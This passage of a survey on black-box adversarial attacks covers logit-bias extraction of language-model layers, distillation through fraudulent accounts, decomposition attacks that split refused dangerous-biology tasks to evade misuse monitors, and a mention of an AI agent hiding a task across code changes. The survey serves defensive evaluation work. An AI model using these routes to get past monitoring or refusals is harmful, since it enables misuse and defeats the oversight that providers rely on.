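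Banning accounts sooner affects RayS more. With a ban after three violations instead of seven, it would need 27 accounts instead of 12, which would add $1.20 at $0.08 per account. The lower limit would also ban many more honest users. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000, and its errors are independent. Of users who upload 1,000 pictures, about 0.008% would reach seven violations, but 8% would reach three. A user who uploads 10,000 pictures would have an 87% chance of being banned even with the limit at seven.

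A fixed number of violations therefore penalises people for uploading a lot. A provider could instead ban accounts by the share of their uploads that the filter flags, which would be much fairer to heavy users. That share would average 0.1% for the honest users in this example, compared with 25% for the adapted RayS and 76% for the ordinary version. The attacker could lower their share by uploading harmless pictures as well. Keeping 79 flagged queries below 1% of the total would take about 7,900 uploads, or a little over three days for one account at X's limit, so the rule would delay this attacker more than it would raise their expenses.

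## Output limits and account monitoring at language-model services

Companies that sell access to language models use many of the same defenses as image services, including limiting what the model returns and watching accounts for suspicious behaviour. Their attackers usually want something other than an adversarial example, such as a copy of the model or help with a task it would refuse. These cases therefore can't show how well the defenses protect a classifier, but they show how output limits and bans work on commercial services, which most image research only simulated.

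### Recovering a model's final layer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. In 2023, OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms, called logprobs, of the five highest probabilities. Customers could also add a number, called a "logit bias", to the logits of chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less often.

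Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, combined these two features to recover the final layer of OpenAI models. This layer turns the model's hidden state, a list of h numbers, into one logit for each token. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h patterns, and once an attacker has h independent lists, any further list is a combination of those. h is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, for example, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

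Take an invented model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Three prompts give these logits:

| Prompt | "cat" | "dog" | "bird" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 |

The third list is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two, so the attacker can tell that the hidden width is 2 without seeing inside the model.

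The first two lists also describe the layer itself. Reading down the columns gives a pair of numbers for each token: (1, 3) for "cat", (2, 1) for "dog", (3, 4) for "bird" and (0, 5) for "fish". The true weights in this example are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Both versions keep the same relationships between tokens; for example, "bird" is the sum of "cat" and "dog" in each. Carlini and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees only the outputs can't get closer to the true weights than a mixed version like this one.

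In a real model, rounding errors keep the lists from matching exactly, so the attacker measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction and looks for a sharp drop. This gave the hidden width to within about 1 on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 directions.

No service returned the full list of logits, so the attacker had to reconstruct it. Adding a large bias to four tokens brings them into the top five, along with the token that was most likely before the bias. The attacker subtracts that token's logprob from the logprob of a biased token, then subtracts the bias. If the bias is 20, the originally most likely token has a logprob of −17.4, and the biased token has a logprob of −1.4, the result is −1.4 + 17.4 − 20 = −4. The biased token's original logit is therefore 4 below that of the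 most likely token. The attacker repeats this with four more tokens in the next query.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues didn't publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5 models, at OpenAI's request. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries.

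The final layer is a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because those aren't linear. The width is still commercially sensitive because it often indicates a model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

### Logit bias without logprobs

The researchers told the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI did so on March 3, 2024. According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both companies limited requests that combine logit bias with logprobs. A developer noticed the effect and reported in the OpenAI forum post *Logit_bias does not work now* that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs.

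Preventing the two features from being used together made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs ten times as much without the combination. At that ratio, extracting the final layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $20,000 instead of $2,000.

An attacker who can set logit biases but can't see logprobs can find the logits by binary search. Suppose the model would write "cat" without a bias, and the logit for "dog" is 4 lower. With a bias of 3.9 on "dog", the model still writes "cat", but with 4.1 it writes "dog". The attacker learns that the gap is between 3.9 and 4.1, just as a change of label locates the decision boundary in a hard-label attack on an image classifier. The simplest version needs about 10 queries per logit. The best version searches for many tokens' logits at once and needs 3.7, about 15 times the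 0.25 needed when the service returns five logprobs.

Removing the logit bias would stop all of these attacks, and Anthropic's models weren't vulnerable because it had never offered one. But customers also use logit bias for legitimate purposes, such as restricting a model to certain answers. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers ban tokens instead, which would preserve some of these uses. They also suggest a decoy, similar to the misleading scores for image classifiers, in which the provider makes the model appear wider than it is by adding random numbers to the hidden state. These numbers have so little weight that they hardly affect the text. In their example, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

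### What the interfaces return in 2026

By 2026, the strongest models returned less information than their predecessors had. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, still listed logit bias and up to 20 logprobs for each position in the text, though not every model supports every setting. In November, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they had turned the model's reasoning off. Developers can do so with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

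Google reversed its policy on returning logprobs within about a year. In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* presented logprobs as a new feature of its cloud platform, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. Developers then reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working overnight. When another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, the forum reply was that Gemini 3.x models intentionally no longer return logprobs. Anthropic offers neither logprobs nor logit bias. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both as "ignored" in requests written for OpenAI's software.

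OpenAI and Google don't explain these restrictions there, so the restrictions may have little to do with the 2024 attack. They also affect honest customers. For example, a program that sorts restaurant reviews into positive, negative and neutral, which was Google's own example in 2025, can use logprobs to identify uncertain classifications.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, presented by Zhang, Rando and colleagues in 2026, shows that the logprobs from a single request can reveal which number format a model uses for its logits. Converting logits into logprobs shifts them all by the same amount, so the attacker tries different shifts until a particular format can represent all 20 values. GPT-4 turned out to use 32-bit numbers, and GPT-4o a 16-bit format. The attack doesn't need logit bias, so OpenAI's 2024 change doesn't prevent it.

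### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

Hiding logprobs doesn't stop a competitor from collecting the model's written answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this with its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

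| Company | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have had to be very strict to make much difference. The accounts may also have been cheap. At the average US price given in the previous section, phone verification for all 24,000 would cost about $6,200.

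Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. It also mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests, much as attackers on image services send unrelated pictures to confuse a detector.

Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through information other than the text. In DeepSeek's case, it found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It used IP addresses and request metadata to attribute the campaigns to specific companies, and some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

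The text of the prompts also provided evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. An image detector like Blacklight compares individual queries, but here the number of prompts and the links between accounts mattered at least as much as the similarity between prompts.

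Anthropic responded with classifiers that look for distillation, tools that detect coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on the educational, security-research and startup accounts that fraudsters most often exploited. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

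Anthropic is reporting on its own detection and uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It doesn't give a false positive rate or estimate how many campaigns it missed. The figures are good evidence that attackers can get thousands of accounts, but weaker evidence that monitoring stops them. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and presents this as a success, but the campaign had already reached 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

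### Similar wording and separate pieces

Similarity between queries is a less reliable sign of an attack in text than in images. Honest users often rephrase a question when they dislike the answer, and a company may send the same instructions with thousands of different documents. The text version of Blacklight relied on the near-copies that attackers produce when they change a text a few words at a time, but people who misuse a chat model don't have to work this way.

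In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into requests that look harmless individually and combines the answers elsewhere. Because these requests share a purpose but may share no wording, a detector that compares wording could miss them and instead flag an honest user who repeats similar wording.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a decomposition attack gains when a service judges each request separately. They wrote 50 difficult multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly because it refused nearly all of them. The score rose to 50.6% when a weaker model combined GPT-5's answers to separate requests. The weaker model alone did little better than guessing, so most of the gain came from GPT-5.

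Brown and colleagues propose recording each user's requests and the answers they receive, and blocking the user once enough evidence of misuse has accumulated. They call their results with such monitors promising. But like the 2019 image detector, this defense works only if the attacker keeps using one account.

A monitor also needs more than a longer history. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program's code. Monitors that were simply given more of the history missed it, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it. The benchmark measures how much misuse monitors catch at a fixed false positive rate.

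*TwinGate* (2026) is a detector for services that can't tell which requests come from the same person. Like Blacklight, it keeps one shared history, but it compares the purpose of requests instead of their exact content. Its designers used contrastive training, the same general approach used for the encoder of the 2019 image detector. They report that it did much better than earlier defenses, including against adaptive attacks.

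### When the service can't link the accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, examined what any such monitor can achieve if the attacker's accounts have no visible connection. They imagine an ideal monitor with access to every request, all of the service's account information, and exact data on what each answer would enable. Even this monitor can't detect who combines the answers. If three accounts each ask for a different piece of a task, the service's records would look the same whether the accounts belong to one attacker or three strangers.

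If the attacker makes only one attempt and doesn't adapt, the monitor can apply stricter rules to new accounts and still block few honest requests, as long as honest customers who ask for the same things as the attacker use established accounts. If their requests also come from new accounts, the monitor can't tell them from the attacker's.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, retries bring the attacker's success rate close to 100% for any low limit on wrongly blocked requests, even against the ideal monitor. For example, if the monitor may block 1% of honest requests and attack requests look the same as honest ones, it might block 1% of all requests at random. A task split into four pieces then gets through on the first attempt with probability 0.99⁴, or 96%. If the attacker can resubmit each blocked piece once, the probability rises to 99.96%.

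They tested this with 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same kinds of help. They required each defense to block no more than 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The 1% limit is ten times looser than the 0.1% that Chen and colleagues set for their image detector, but none of the ten defenses they tried both met the limits and stopped the attacks. They also ran a modified version of TwinGate under the same conditions. An attacker who used the service's blocking decisions to adapt succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who didn't adapt. OARS had exploited the same kind of feedback from image detectors.

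The tests were deliberately hard, since every piece of every task was something honest customers also ask for. Real attackers may leave more clues. Anthropic, for example, found shared payment methods and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts. That campaign was the smallest of the three but still took over 150,000 exchanges, while a task with four pieces needs only a handful of requests. Monitoring across accounts therefore probably works better against model copying than against small tasks.

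Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that companies building on its models attach a stable identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of a whole company. If a company sends no identifiers and its traffic looks like hacking, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire company.

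Mistakes can harm honest users. OpenAI couldn't reverse a block on an individual identifier when it published that guide, and it warns that reporting a mistaken check doesn't immediately remove it. Carlini and colleagues point out that a shared store of all customers' requests could also create serious privacy risks. Blocking by identifier avoids those risks but leaves it to the companies that use OpenAI's models to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, as OpenAI tells them to do.

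## What a black-box test can and cannot show about robustness

A successful black-box attack proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can send it the resulting image and get the wrong label, but a failed attack shows only that one method found nothing with the settings, query limit and perturbation budget used. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal". A defense is fully effective only if no attack can get past it, and nobody can test every possible attack.

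Testing on random inputs is even weaker. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs, but an attacker looks for that fault on purpose.

### Zero successes on 100 images

Suppose a tester runs an attack on 100 randomly chosen images and it never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

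p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the attack succeeds on at most about 3% of such images. With 20 images the limit is 14%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. These limits account only for chance in which images the tester picked. They do not apply to a different attack, or to the same attack with different settings.

In an extreme example, *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) tested a hard-label attack called BAGS on 100 CIFAR-10 images, against a detector that gives wrong labels to suspicious queries. BAGS succeeded on none of the images with its standard settings, but on 93 after a learning algorithm had tuned them. The 3% limit was a fair estimate for standard BAGS, but it was no guide to the defense's overall robustness.

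One simple check would have warned the tester. Standard BAGS succeeded on only 5% of the images when there was no detector at all, so the detector had almost nothing to prevent. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model without the defense for this reason. Several of their other checks also need nothing but queries:

- Doubling the number of steps shouldn't raise the success rate. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
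- A larger perturbation budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%.
- With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no model can do better than guess. A higher reported accuracy means that the attack isn't working.

A tester should also combine attacks image by image, as a real attacker would. If one attack fools the model on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30, each test on its own suggests that the model withstands attack on 70 images, but it withstands both on only 40. If ten attacks all fail on the same 100 images, the 3% limit also applies to an attacker who tries all ten.

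### Few adversarial examples, or a blocked search

An attack may fail because the model has few adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, or because it has many but something keeps the attacker from finding them. Both cases can produce the same success rate in a black-box test. But if the defense only blocks the search, the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker could find them with a transfer attack, a better search method or a stolen copy of the weights.

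Score distortions such as AAA and detectors such as Blacklight work entirely by blocking the search, since they leave the classifier itself unchanged.

A tester with white-box access can investigate whether a defense reduces the number of adversarial examples or only makes them harder to find. The tester can switch off the detector, use the true scores, and replace random noise with one fixed value. If an attack then succeeds, the defense was blocking the search. If a strong gradient-based attack still fails, the model probably has fewer adversarial examples near the tested inputs, although a better attack might find some.

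For some models, a mathematical proof can show that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of a particular image. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available. But in 2019 the proofs mostly required specially designed networks and covered only small distances, and a proof for one set of images gives no guarantee for new images that customers upload.

### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

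White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as black-box ones, because an attacker who has the weights can also send queries. If a black-box attack does better, the model's gradients are probably missing or misleading, which researchers call gradient masking.

The two-pixel image from the first section shows how this happens. The image (0.50, 0.50) has a margin of 0.12, and (0.45, 0.55) has a margin of −0.03. Suppose the provider rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.05 before classification. A tiny change to the original no longer affects the scores, so the gradient there is zero and a white-box attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. An attacker who can only send queries might try changing both pixels by 0.05, up or down. One of the four combinations is (0.45, 0.55), so the attacker finds the adversarial example within four queries.

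The white-box attacker can fix this by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. That gives (2, −1), and one step of 0.05 against its signs leads to the same image, so the weakness was still there and the rounding had only kept one method from finding it.

Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of gradient masking when a black-box attack beats a gradient-based one, and they advise testers to examine the individual images on which this happens. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists this among several warning signs. Another is when sampling 100,000 or more random points around an image finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses a query attack called SPSA as a baseline that every white-box attack in the comparison should beat if the gradients are sound.

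*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) cites a 2014 result in which a network trained on adversarial examples made slightly more errors on examples transferred from another model than on white-box ones.

Defenses often hide their gradients and also gain some real robustness. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), both have probably happened when a defense does very well against white-box attacks but only fairly well against black-box ones.

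Comparing white-box and black-box attacks can't rule out that a defense is blocking the search for adversarial examples, because it may obstruct both kinds of attack. Rounded scores can stop a score-based attack, and in 2019 random noise was the most common reason black-box attacks failed. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest including a hard-label attack, which a defense is less likely to disrupt by accident.

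### A flawed model that passes every query test

Cryptography sets a more basic limit on what queries can reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a model. The company can add a hidden mechanism based on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can easily check. If an input contains a valid signature, hidden in details too small to matter, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as it would without the mechanism.

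Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original give different outputs. If the original had no adversarial examples, the altered model would do as well as the original on every practical query test, but anyone with the key could turn any input into an adversarial example.

With white-box access, a careful reader of the model's code would find this particular mechanism. But for certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and training data. These results concern a trainer who deliberately hides a weakness. Ordinary image classifiers aren't built this way, and attackers find adversarial examples for them fairly easily. Still, the proofs show that no general test can certify a model from an untrusted supplier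 as robust.

### Nine defenses against a better-informed attacker

Around 2020, most new defenses were tested almost only against white-box attacks. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Most of the nine changed each image before classifying it, combined several models, or did both.

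In the main test, the attacker could query the defended model and had between 1% and 100% of its original training images. The attacker used the defended model to label these images and others the attacker generated, then trained a substitute model on the labels. The attacker then used six white-box methods to produce adversarial examples on the substitute and sent them to the defended model. A second attacker had all the training data but couldn't send queries while building the substitute.

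Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each defense improved a model's accuracy on adversarial images compared with no defense. Against the attacker with all the training data, seven of the nine defenses added less than 25 percentage points on each dataset, whichever method the attacker used, and some did worse than no defense.

The exceptions lowered accuracy on ordinary images or gave inconsistent gains. Buffer Zones, which rejects an image unless several models all give it the same label, gained 66.7 points in one CIFAR-10 experiment but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 points. A statistical test called The Odds Are Odd gained 31.9 points in the same experiment. Against attackers with varying amounts of data, its gain averaged 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. Both defenses reject suspicious images instead of labelling them, so the attacker gets fewer labels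 for training the substitute.

The study is now mainly of historical interest for query attacks, because it didn't include any that work without a substitute model. Mahmood and colleagues left those out, arguing that even slight randomness defeats them, but PopSkipJump weakened that argument a year later. The researchers also left out adversarial training because they wanted to measure each defense on its own.

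They mainly argue that white-box robustness doesn't guarantee black-box robustness. This seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, who hold that it does, but the two groups mean different things by "white-box robustness". A model that resists every possible white-box attack must also resist every black-box attack, since a white-box attacker could use the same methods. But a model that has only passed a few white-box tests may have done so through gradient masking, in which case a black-box attack can still succeed.

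### Adversarially trained models

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, studied adversarial training, which the 2020 tests had left out. They ran 13 black-box attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. Every attack succeeded on fewer than 17% of the images. The success rate of LGV, a transfer attack, was 87.39% against an ordinary model and 2.17% against an adversarially trained one.

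A comparison with AutoAttack, a standard white-box test, shows that these failures partly reflect real robustness. The table gives success rates against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and against Swin-L, a much larger model with more elaborate adversarial training. TREMBA is a hybrid attack that uses substitute models to narrow its search before it queries the target.

| Attack | Access | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
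|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | white-box | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | scores | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | labels | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | scores and substitutes | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| LGV | substitute only | 2.92% | 1.03% |

AutoAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 44% of images and Swin-L on about a quarter, so many of the other images probably had no adversarial example within the budget. The black-box Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 16% of images. A tester with only the black-box results would conclude that ResNet-50 withstands attack on 84% of images, when the true figure is at most 56%.

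Some of the low success rates also reflect the attacker's choices. Against Swin-L, a hybrid attack called BASES succeeded on 1.26% of images with ordinary substitute models and on 12.55% when the substitutes included adversarially trained models. The perturbation budget matters too, and 4/255 is less than a third of the usual 0.05. This difference may partly explain why DPAttack fooled an adversarially trained model on about half of the images.

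White-box results predicted black-box results fairly well across the nine defended models, with one exception. The model ranked second on a public white-box leaderboard did worse against several transfer attacks than older, lower-ranked models. It combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples built on ordinary substitute models exploit the ordinary network. This exception supports the 2020 recommendation to run both white-box and black-box tests.

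### Which secrets a defense can rely on

Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have followed since the 1880s, is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. Relying on a hidden design is called security by obscurity. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to black-box settings as well. A tester should assume that the attacker knows which defense the provider uses, even if the attacker doesn't have the model's weights.

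They accept a secret if the provider can easily replace it after a leak and if an attacker can't extract it through queries. These conditions separate the secrets in the earlier sections quite clearly:

| Secret | Can the provider replace it? | Can queries reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise drawn for each query | yes, it is new every time | nothing lasting to reveal |
| Blacklight's salts | yes, but old fingerprints become useless | no known method |
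| Interval width of a score distortion | yes | probably, from jumps in the scores |
| Encoder of the 2019 detector | by training a new one | slowly, through bans |
| Weights of the classifier | only by training a new model | partly, through a substitute |
| General design of the defense | only by changing to another defense | often, from how the service reacts |

A salt is close to an ideal secret because the provider can replace it instantly. Blacklight already empties its store regularly, so the provider can change the salt at a reset without losing anything. But a secret protects a defense only if the attacker needs it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* showed that OARS defeated Blacklight without learning the salts.

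Leaked weights are much harder to deal with. Training a new model is expensive and may not help much, because adversarial examples often transfer between models trained for the same task. The attacker can also study the leaked copy offline for as long as necessary, without any detector recording the queries.

### A fair but narrower claim

Many services keep their weights secret, and a provider may reasonably care most about the attackers it faces. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argues that the black-box setting fits many real situations better than the white-box setting, and that an attack that costs too much or fails under a query limit is less of a threat. Carlini and colleagues also accept that the purpose of an evaluation should determine the test. A company protecting a spam filter on its own servers needs a different evaluation from one that wants to know how badly a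 self-driving car's vision could fail.

On this view, a black-box test is a valid way to test a service, and a white-box attack doesn't refute a claim of robustness that covers only attackers without the weights. But such a claim no longer holds if the weights leak. It also needs a stated query limit, because an attacker with unlimited queries can eventually learn the model's behaviour completely.

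In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat black-box and white-box access as the two ends of a scale and ask how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half as much damage as the best white-box attack. They assume the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training data.

After the queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for changing every possible input. Let P be the highest probability that any single plan works on a model trained on random data, and let κ be the attacker's permitted failure rate. The number of queries q must then satisfy

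q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ) / P]

An attacker who receives q yes-or-no answers can end up with at most 2^q different plans. If each plan works on at most one in 1,000 of the possible models, then together the plans work on at most 2^q in 1,000. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs 2^q to be at least 990, which takes at least ten queries.

Unlike a failed attack, a bound like this holds for every method, including those not yet invented. But Głuch and Urbanke prove useful bounds only for simple artificial tasks. In one, the classifier gives each point the label of its nearest training example, and the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. They suspect that neural networks may be much less secure. Their bound also applies to a plan for altering all inputs, so an attacker who wants to alter just one photograph may need fewer queries.

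### Attackers and defenders that learn

For real image classifiers, testers have to rely on experiments, and the results depend on how well they tune the attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a program to do this tuning through reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and learns from a reward. During an attack, the program adjusted four settings of BAGS or three of HopSkipJump, such as the size of the nudges. Against the strongest defenses on CIFAR-10, it also learned when to disguise images and by how much.

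The defender was also trained. It uses an encoder like the 2019 detector's to compare each query with the last one it classified as part of an attack. If the two are within a certain radius, it returns the model's second-ranked label instead of rejecting the query. The radius is fixed in the basic version and set separately for each query in the learned version. On average, half of the traffic came from honest customers.

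The table shows the percentage of 100 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks that ended within an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the original image after up to 5,000 queries. This limit excludes queries used to train the attacker.

| Defense | BAGS: standard | BAGS: learned | HopSkipJump: standard | HopSkipJump: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detector with fixed radius | 0% | 93% | 7% | 85% |
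| Blacklight | 0% | 98% | 15% | 78% |
| Detector with learned radius | 0% | 30% | 0% | 2% |

A tester who used only the standard attacks would rate all three defenses highly and couldn't tell which was best. The learned attacks reveal a large difference between them. They also beat Blacklight by learning from its labels, even though in this experiment it returned misleading labels instead of refusals. Hiding refusals did hinder OARS, the 2023 method, which learns from them. Its version of BAGS succeeded only 1% of the time and its version of HopSkipJump 50%.

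Both learned attacks still succeeded every time when adversarial training was the only defense. This is consistent with the *RobustBlack* results because the learned attacks could make larger changes. An ℓ2 distance of 3 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a typical change of 0.054 per pixel value, more than three times the 4/255 in the *RobustBlack* tests.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that a robustness measurement is reliable only if the attacker adapts to the defense, and that a defense should be trusted only after it is tested against the best possible attacker. Their results support the first conclusion well, but nobody can verify that a defense has met the second standard, because nobody knows whether a given attacker is the best possible one. Their attacker tunes two existing methods and a set of image transformations, and they acknowledge that a program can't yet invent new attack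 techniques.

After further training against the learned HopSkipJump attack, their detector reduced that attack's success to 0 out of 100. The OARS version of HopSkipJump then succeeded against it 50% of the time. Retraining the detector against OARS cut this to 5%, but an attacker could adapt again. When both sides learned at the same time, HopSkipJump's success rate ranged from 1% in the defender's best run to 23% in the attacker's best run.

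### Wording the claim

A black-box test can support a precise claim about a service, but it cannot show that the service's model is robust. The claim should name the attacks, who tuned them, and what those people knew about the defense. It should also give the perturbation budget, what the service returns, the query limit, and how often the same attacks succeed without the defense. For a detector, the 2026 checklist adds the false positive rate and the results after random restarts.

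Suppose testers who know a defense's design, but not its salts or the model's weights, tune five named attacks against it. The attacks succeed on 90 of 100 random images without the defense and on none with it. The provider could then state, with 95% confidence, that these five attacks together succeed on at most 3% of similar images. This claim would apply when the service returns only labels, no pixel value changes by more than 0.05, and the attacker sends at most 10,000 queries per image from any number of accounts.
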